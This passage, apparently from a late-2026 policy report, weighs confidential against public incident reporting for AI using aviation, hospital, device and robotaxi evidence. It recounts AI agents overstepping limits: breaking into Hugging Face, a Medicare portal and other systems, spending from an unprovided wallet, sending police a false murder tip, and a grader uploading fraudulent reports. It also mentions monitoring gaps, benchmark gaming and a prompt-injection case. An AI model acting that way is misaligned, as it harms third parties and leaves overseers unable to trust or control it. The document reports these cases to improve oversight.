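The calculation favours the open system by assuming that everyone who could act on a report reads the public register. If only half of them did, the open system would score 10, and the confidential system would need to reach just over a sixth of them to do better. The calculation also treats all reports as equally useful. Confidential reports may be franker about causes, which would favour confidentiality. But the extra 40 reports may mostly repeat the first 20, and removing names can remove details that an engineer needs.

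### Aviation

NASA's reporting system now receives reports at a pace of more than 100,000 a year. Many aviation workers clearly trust it, but the total does not show what fraction of events they report, or how many reports they would file without the promise that the regulator will usually waive the penalty.

Denmark came closer to testing that promise. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake could face punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free from punishment. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from about 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* by the Global Aviation Information Network (2004), an international safety coalition.

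Most of that jump came from types of event that controllers had not previously reported at all. Losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. Reports of these rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, roughly the same threefold increase as in the invented example. This happened within a single organisation whose staff and equipment had not changed much. But Parliament introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

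One US system, however, attracts many reports without confidentiality. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that airlines, pilots and others report 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the FAA's systems. Reporting is largely voluntary, and anyone can search the database. In 2009 the FAA proposed keeping the database closed, fearing that publicity would discourage reports, but opened it that April after public objections. Reports kept rising, probably helped by the attention the problem had received that January, when an airliner landed on the Hudson River after hitting a flock of geese. Few people blame a pilot for hitting a goose, which also matters. Publicity seems to do little harm to reporting when the reports are not embarrassing, but an AI developer's report of a control incident usually will be.

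An AI scheme could also copy the wildlife system's use of overlapping sources. At least ten other systems feed reports into it, and air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the total and added information to another 7 per cent. Researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many strikes no one reported. They could not do this with a single confidential channel in which one company reports on its own internal tests.

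#### Did the reports make flying safer?

NASA has sent an average of about 160 safety alerts a year since 1976. The alerts are evidence that NASA uses the reports it collects, but it cannot order a repair, and the number of alerts doesn't show whether recipients acted on them. People can also learn from reports in ways the statistics don't capture, such as when a pilot reads an excerpt in the newsletter and then double-checks a clearance.

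US airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than they did in the 1970s, but it is unclear whether the reporting system contributed a lot or only a little, because airlines made other safety improvements over the same period. The crash that led to the system also prompted the FAA to require ground proximity warnings, which alert pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. Airlines had to install them by the end of 1975, months before NASA opened its reporting programme. Airlines later adopted collision-avoidance equipment, more reliable engines, better simulators and new methods of training crews to work together. All the large airlines got these improvements at around the same time, and all their pilots could report to NASA, so there is no group of airlines without a reporting system to compare them with.

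### Medicine

Hospitals provide better estimates of what goes unreported, because researchers can check patients' charts for errors that staff never reported.

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their internal incident systems contained harmful events that doctors had found by reviewing patients' records. The records came from a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. The systems had captured about 14 per cent of the events. For roughly six in ten of all the events, staff had not thought they should report them. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

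Fear of blame could explain some of the second group, but it does not explain the first well. A nurse who regards an infection as an ordinary complication will not report it, however strong the privilege. This is the most useful finding in the medical literature for AI, because the OpenAI staff who saw the message-board activity and the 27 June alert also did not recognise what they were seeing.

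#### Patient safety organisations

Five years after Congress created the patient safety privilege, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 17 patient safety organisations and found that few had signed contracts with hospitals or begun to receive data.

Uptake later improved. The inspector general's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found in a survey that 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation. Of those, 97 per cent found it valuable and 80 per cent believed that its feedback had helped prevent future events. These hospitals had chosen to take part, so their opinions probably overstate the scheme's value, and nobody checked patients' records to see whether the feedback had prevented anything. Still, hospitals would have little reason to keep sending analyses if they found the feedback useless.

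The national part of the plan did worse. Congress had wanted the organisations to pool their data to reveal patterns that no single hospital could see. Incompatible formats slowed the pooling, and the federal network that combines the data published its first results only in 2019, 14 years after the law. The privilege raised the number of frank analyses well before it raised the share of hospitals that could learn from them. Some hospitals also remained unsure how far courts would respect the privilege.

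#### England's national system

The National Health Service in England set up its National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. The reports it received did not name patients or staff. By the late 2010s it was receiving more than two million a year, and few confidential schemes in any industry have collected more.

In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared a large English hospital's incident reports with their own review of the notes from 1,006 admissions. The two methods together identified 324 incidents, of which the reporting system had caught 54, or 17 per cent. It did worse on incidents that harmed patients, recording six of the 110 admissions that involved one. In 2005, hospital trusts had told the National Audit Office that they thought far fewer incidents went unreported, about 22 per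 cent.

One hospital cannot represent a whole country, and its case notes missed 21 of the 324 incidents, which appeared only in the reporting system. But the American study, which used a different design and a national sample, produced a similar figure.

Collecting reports also proved easier than learning from them. *Safety First*, a 2006 review for the Department of Health, concluded that the national system was not yet delivering good routine information about the patterns and causes of harm. But Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) found that hospitals that reported more also tended to have a better safety culture, as measured by staff surveys, although reporting rates showed no clear relationship with death rates. A regulator who treated many reports as evidence that a hospital was dangerous would therefore have punished some hospitals with a better safety culture. Regulators could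 easily make the same mistake with AI developers.

### Medical devices: compulsory and mostly public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a system much closer to what supporters of a public record want. It puts most of the reports it receives about pacemakers, infusion pumps and other medical devices in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

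A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and doctors may report voluntarily. The FDA removes names and other protected details before publishing reports, and for some years it let certain manufacturers file some reports outside the public database.

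The estimate people most often quote about MAUDE predates it. In *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), the GAO concluded that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals had no federal duty to report until Congress imposed one in 1990, partly in response to this finding. The figure therefore shows how little a largely voluntary system had collected and should not be used to measure MAUDE today.

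More recent evidence suggests that compulsion helped but left large gaps. After reports of contaminated medical scopes and of surgical tools that spread cancer, the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals in December 2015. Some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries as the law required, and staff often did not know the rules or had not been trained in them. Manufacturers, which have specialist staff, do better. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports. About 71 per cent arrived within 30 days, but 9 per cent took more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or unusable dates. The study covers only reports that were eventually filed.

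Congress also barred private litigants from using a hospital's device report in court unless the hospital knew the report contained false information. Hospitals still under-reported, which again suggests that ignorance and lack of time matter alongside fear of lawsuits.

In at least one case, publicity led to more reports. Power morcellators are surgical tools that cut tissue into small pieces, and they can spread an undetected cancer. The GAO found in 2017 that the FDA had received no reports of this until December 2013, when a patient's case drew wide attention. By September 2015 it had received 285. Many were about old events, apparently because doctors and patients had not realised that a tool which worked as designed could have caused the harm. A confidential alert might have reached the surgeons, but it would not have reached the patients, some of whom filed reports themselves.

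Within AI, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's news-based entries on self-driving cars with California's compulsory collision reports over 85 months. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers used each series to judge which phase of risk the industry was in, the two results agreed in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

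Compulsory public reporting can therefore collect far more than journalists do, even from companies with reputations to protect. But those companies know that another driver, a passer-by or the police may see a collision. The closest equivalent in AI is an incident at another organisation that monitors its own systems, and in several recent cases nobody was monitoring them.

### How recent AI incidents came to light

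On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had reached the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic and its testing partner had believed that the test machines had no internet connection. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

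Even that search missed a fourth case, from January, which turned up only in August after a much larger search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

In October, Anthropic also disclosed four kinds of unintended action by Claude, some of them on federal, state and local government sites, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). They included sending the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved killing. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden destructive submissions and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department's notification of the tip went to spam. Neither side knew about the tip until Anthropic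 found it in test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

A company can learn quickly from one incident and still draw too narrow a lesson from it. The 20 incomplete visa applications, which belong to the same set of disclosures, are an example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August, so most happened after Anthropic had finished its first review. That review covered hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, so it was not designed to find a model filling in forms on live websites.

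On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases and a voluntary procedure for disclosing others. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations take longer, though these are often the cases that people outside OpenAI need to know about.

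By mid-October the list had 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The newest four were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI did not discover the spending until September. On the same day in June, OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack.

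#### The Medicare breach

The delay in Australia is the best documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

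OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an address that the agency uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister criticised OpenAI for taking so long to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but the government also added to the delay.

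The table puts the cases with known dates side by side.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
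| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

### Detection failure or reluctance?

Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the false police tip and Anthropic's notice to the police. For the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July, detection took at least 12 weeks and notice took three days. A promise of confidentiality would not have sped up detection in either case.

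The Medicare case is more mixed. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least another 29 before it sent the email. A month is a long time for a government agency not to know that its portal is vulnerable. OpenAI may have been checking its findings, taking legal advice, or working through many other cases. A safe harbour would help with the legal concerns, whereas a deadline for notifying victims would limit the delay from all three causes.

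OpenAI clearly knew about one episode and kept quiet about it. Its agents had written to outside websites, including a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their account on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it had considered the episode similar to examples it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

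If that explanation is accurate, OpenAI held back the wiki episode because it judged the matter unimportant, not because it feared a lawsuit. A clearly defined duty to report would do more to change that sort of judgement than legal protection, which would do little. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events".

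However, the known cases probably make detection look like a larger part of the problem than it is, because they exclude any incident that a company noticed and kept secret. Both developers also disclosed their cases after the Hugging Face attack, when reporters, attorneys general and the White House were paying attention, and they might behave differently under less scrutiny.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives limited evidence of what confidentiality can add. It lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and took 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. These numbers cannot be used to compare open and confidential reporting, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and was not running a reporting scheme. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's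 reports on its own models, so ranking companies by their number of cases would make the company that published the most look the most dangerous.

METR also noted that none of the 44 agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Detection therefore looks fixable, at least for agents like those. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and to the training runs in which models learn by trial and error, while Anthropic switched off live internet access for internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. But automated monitoring has its own weaknesses. When an OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission, the AI system grading its work did not consistently flag the behaviour. On 6 October another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports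 of its own findings.

The invented numbers from earlier were based on developers noticing all 100 events. If developers noticed only 30 and reported the same proportions as before, the open system would get six reports and the confidential one would get 18. If better monitoring of the agents then raised the number noticed to 90, the open system would also get 18. In this example, better monitoring would add as many reports as a complete legal shield, and doing both would produce 54.

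#### What the public disclosures taught

Anthropic's July review is also evidence about the second half of the calculation, how many people use a report. Within two days of a short public statement by OpenAI, Anthropic had started a search that found three break-ins and led it to stop its hacking tests. A confidential system would be unlikely to prompt a faster response. A safety body might have achieved the same with a private alert to the few companies that run such tests, but an anonymous notice about "an agent" at "a developer" would have seemed less urgent than the news that a main rival's models had attacked a well-known company.

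OpenAI also kept adding to its list without any legal protection, while 15 state attorneys general were demanding that it preserve evidence. This is evidence against the strongest claim for confidentiality, that companies disclose nothing useful unless the law protects them. But the list may be incomplete, and its entries may be less frank than protected reports would be. California's lawsuit of 16 November provides a rough test. If OpenAI disclosed fewer cases afterwards, while its monitoring found as many as before, that would suggest that litigation deters disclosure.

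Official counts may also soon be available in the yearly summaries that California begins in 2027. A low count in the first summary would not show that developers were hiding incidents, because the law's threshold excludes nearly every case described here. We would learn more from a high count, since it would mean that events unknown to the public had met the threshold.

### A fairer test

The hospital studies are more informative than most aviation figures because they counted events without relying on anyone to report them. A trial for AI would need a similar count. Every participating developer would keep full logs of its agents' work, and independent auditors would search a random sample of the logs for control incidents and near misses, using one definition. The reports could then be compared with the auditors' count, which would be at or close to the true total.

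Developers would then report under two sets of rules. Under one, reports would be confidential and nobody could use them in lawsuits or enforcement. Under the other, the authority would publish them and the ordinary law would apply. The duty to report would be the same under both, which it was not in the Danish comparison. There are too few frontier developers to put half in each group, so each company could operate under one set of rules for six months and then switch, with the order chosen at random. If events were independent, a few dozen audited events under each set of rules would be enough to tell a reporting rate of 20 per cent from one of 60 per cent. Events within one company are not independent, so the trial would have to run longer.

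Besides counting reports, the researchers would need to measure learning. For each lesson, they would list in advance who could act on it, then check some months later how many had received it and how many had changed anything. They might ask whether other developers had searched their logs for the same failure, as Anthropic did in July, and whether auditors found it happening less often. Multiplying the share of events reported by the share of people reached would give each system a score, so the two could be compared. Separately comparing companies with and without thorough monitoring would show how much underreporting had causes other than the law.

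GovAI's proposed safe-harbour trials could use this design. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could make the first counts if their contracts let them read the raw logs and publish the totals.

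## What harm publication does, by type of record

Auditors could publish a count of incidents without giving much away. Publishing the records behind the count is riskier, and people who object to it often run four different harms together:

- attackers may learn how to repeat a failure on purpose
- competitors may get for nothing what a developer paid to find out
- users may find their private data in public
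- a test may stop working once models train on its questions.

These harms affect different people, and some fade much faster than others. Publication can also embarrass a company or help someone sue it. That affects how candidly companies report, but it isn't in itself a reason to withhold a record from the public.

### Help to attackers

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the software flaws they find. Peter Swire, a law professor, proposed in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that disclosure helps if attackers learn little from it and defenders learn a lot they can use.

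Publishing a software flaw pushes companies to fix it, but can also lead to more attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the chance of a repair at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million Windows computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose, in some cases as much as 100,000-fold.

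The usual compromise is to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish after it is fixed. This has worked for at least some AI products. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away a user's data. They published the method after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so other companies could then check their own assistants for it.

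Many weaknesses in AI models can't be patched the way software flaws can. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned against copying the habits of software security for this reason. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely available models. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots, so one developer's fix doesn't make such a finding safe to publish.

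On the other hand, attackers may not want the finding. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. That could change as AI agents make sophisticated attacks cheaper. An agent that can write its own exploits may also need only a hint, whereas a human attacker in 2012 needed instructions, so removing the working code before publication may no longer be enough.

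Publication does harm mostly when a record describes weaknesses that an outsider can exploit. The explanation for why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is that they had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Publishing that explanation helps test designers a great deal and criminals very little.

### Damage to tests

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined how much training on published questions inflates scores by testing models on about a thousand new problems written to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of inflated scores.

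Publication has done more harm to harder tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks. Agents with internet access don't need to have trained on the answers because they can search for them online, as Trajectory Labs' agents did on Epoch AI's website.

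The direction of the error depends on the test. If a model has memorised answers about making a pathogen, it will look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A test of behaviour is more likely to make a model look safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A published test of whether an agent will break out of its sandbox could therefore give false reassurance.

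Evaluators have found ways to publish results while withholding sensitive material. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) kept its 322 questions out of public view but reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. These results showed that the model could outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work without revealing how to do that work. The WMDP benchmark (2024) instead published 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons after filtering out sensitive material, on the theory that the remaining questions measure related knowledge without supplying the dangerous part. Publishing the questions lets anyone rerun the test, but it also lets developers train their models on them.

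Developers now do much the same in the reports they issue with new models. They usually publish scores on dangerous-capability tests and some description of the method, but withhold the most sensitive tasks and answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

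### Exposure of private data

An agent's log can contain any data the agent processed, including a user's emails, browsing history and health questions. Removing names doesn't reliably keep people anonymous. In August 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each user's name replaced by a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 from her searches as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL withdrew the file, but copies still circulate.

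This harm hardly lessens over time, but it is the easiest of the four to avoid, because the lesson of an incident rarely depends on whose data the agent saw. An editor can usually replace a customer's message with a description of it. But when the failure is in the content itself, as with a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, a paraphrase may leave out what went wrong.

Keeping the records unpublished doesn't remove all the danger. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that reports would leak and that attackers would target the reporting system itself.

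### Loss of competitive advantage

Companies rarely let outsiders see enough to judge whether publication would help a rival. The best recent case is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people, and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

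#### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation doesn't mention attackers, users' data or spoiled tests. If rivals learned Anthropic's methods, the company would lose part of its lead, which is a private harm. The public would be harmed too if faster AI development is dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern counted without seeing the redacted passages.

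Earlier reviews suggest that Anthropic most wants to hide the speed of research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's case that its models would not misbehave in dangerous ways. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but removed nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since the reviewers had read only the company's internal report and had fewer secrets to reveal. A year earlier, METR (2025) found the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance and accurately marked.

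#### What a reader can still check

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes what the public version includes and omits. That version includes METR's main estimate and its view that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It also includes the benchmark analysis, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

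Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This information would help a reader judge whether the acceleration will continue.

A reader can therefore see how uncertain the benchmark estimate is, but can't reproduce the overall judgement. Public scores don't help much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain given the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

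The public version was still useful. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

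A redacted summary can also mislead. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A rival probably couldn't have used the company's doubts about its estimate, but those doubts would have changed how the public read it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

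#### A request from Parliament

In late November a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He recognised the case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

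Byrne's distinction is sound, because a rival gains nothing from a document that only a committee reads. Anthropic would need a different objection, such as the risk of a leak. Its stated reason should also weaken with time. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, its methods from October 2026 will probably go out of date sooner than older ones did. A redaction with an expiry date would protect Anthropic's lead while it lasted, and later let readers check whether the company had used commercial sensitivity to hide something else.

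### A natural comparison: automated vehicle crashes

In the US, some companies publish their accounts of automated vehicle incidents and others don't. Under Standing General Order 2021-01, makers and operators of these vehicles must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. IIHS (2026), an insurance industry research institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

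#### The order's current terms

The order covers self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Its third amendment took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing, and companies report lesser collisions monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. Consumer Reports objects that the amendment dropped the towing rule for driver assistance.

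In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the agency expects each report to take about two hours to prepare. It estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million, which is small for an industry of this size.

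NHTSA receives every report in full and updates a public dataset monthly, after removing personal information. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lists three fields that a company may keep out of the public version as confidential business information:

- the version of the automated driving feature
- whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for
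- the written narrative of the crash.

These are the fields a safety researcher would most want, because together they can show whether a software update caused a problem, whether the car was somewhere it should not have been, and what happened. Without them, the dataset still shows when and where the crash occurred and how severe the outcome was.

#### Did openness hurt the companies that published?

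Through 2025 Waymo published its crash narratives, while Tesla marked its own confidential. Waymo still expanded to new cities, and in February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, which suggests that the narratives gave away no valuable secrets. Waymo had gone to court to keep its safety procedures secret, but it evidently saw little danger in publishing the narratives.

Publishing narratives can even help a company. Many of Waymo's describe another driver hitting a stopped Waymo car. With the narrative blacked out, such a crash looks much like one the Waymo car caused. Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which people are more likely to believe when they can look up the individual crashes.

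Tesla's strongest argument is for withholding the version field. In a lawsuit that the *Washington Post* brought to obtain fuller data, Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its system performed. That harm is plausible, but it doesn't justify withholding other facts about a crash, such as whether the car hit a cyclist.

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi subsidiary, suffered more than any other company, and it had told regulators too little. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and it paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. General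 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to publish, and one with a good safety record has less to fear from publishing. Waymo might have grown even faster if it had hidden its narratives. The dataset is also a poor basis for ranking companies, because it doesn't give the miles each fleet drove, and NHTSA warns that it may count some crashes twice. Withholding a narrative from the public doesn't protect a company from NHTSA, which reads the full version. Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, noted that NHTSA had already used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls.

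AI developers would also have less to gain from publishing narratives than Waymo does. In a control incident, the agent causes the problem by definition, so a narrative will seldom show that the company was not at fault. The crash reports therefore support the narrower conclusion that publishing an account of what a system did, without the methods behind it, appears to do its maker little competitive harm.

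### The harms by type of record

Publishing raw logs can cause all four harms, often through material on the same page. That is a good reason not to publish whole logs, but it doesn't justify withholding a chronology drawn from them.

Incident reports carry the least risk, because the most important information in them is what happened and to whom. Near-miss reports are similar, except that the gap they describe may still be open. A root-cause analysis needs more care, since it may explain how a monitor works and what it fails to catch.

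Publishing red-team findings does harm mainly by helping attackers, but it can also make the prompts less useful as tests. Developers reuse them to check whether a repair has worked. Once the prompts are public, later models may learn to refuse those exact words and stay vulnerable to slightly different ones.

Evaluation results need splitting, because the tasks and answers are far more dangerous to publish than the scores and the conditions of the test.

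Nobody has measured these harms on a common scale, so the ratings in the table are rough.

| Record | Help to attackers | Competitive loss | Private data | Damage to tests | Does the harm fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw logs** | High if they contain a working exploit | High | High | Medium; high if they contain answers | Partly; the privacy harm lasts |
| **Incident reports** | Low after repair | Low | Low without names | Very low | Yes, usually within weeks |
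| **Near-miss reports** | Medium until repair | Low | Low | Low | Yes, after repair |
| **Root-cause analyses** | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium if they explain the scoring | Yes, as the developer replaces its systems |
| **Red-team findings** | High | Low to medium | Low | Medium to high | Slowly; other models may share the weakness |
| **Evaluation scores and conditions** | Low | Medium before release, then low | None | Very low | Yes, largely at release |
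| **Evaluation tasks and answers** | High for weapons and hacking, otherwise low | Medium | Usually none | High | Only when evaluators retire the test; weapons knowledge stays dangerous |

### One report in three versions

Since the harms attach to particular passages, an authority can issue the same report at several levels of detail. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, is testing an agent that orders stock for pharmacies. The regulator's version might read:

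> At 23:40 on 3 March the practice ordering system failed during a test. The agent found a login to a real wholesaler, Tarn Supplies, in its test files and placed 14 orders. The on-call engineer received an alert at 23:52, mistook the orders for practice orders and closed it. Tarn phoned at 08:30 the next morning. Larkfield attaches the agent's full log, its instructions, the alert rule and notes of staff interviews. Codes replace the names of six Tarn customers whose addresses the agent saw.

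This version omits the customers' names and anything about how Larkfield trained the model, neither of which the regulator needs. An investigator can compare the engineer's account with the log and ask why a test folder contained a working login.

Other developers would receive something shorter, with a way to look for the same fault:

> A Larkfield agent left its test environment when the practice system failed. It had been told to complete every order and had no permitted way to stop. Its test files contained a login to a real supplier. The alert did not show whether the orders were real. You can check your own agents by switching off the practice system partway through a task, in a sealed environment, and counting how often the agent looks for another. Larkfield's agent looked for another in 18 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 after Larkfield gave it a way to stop.

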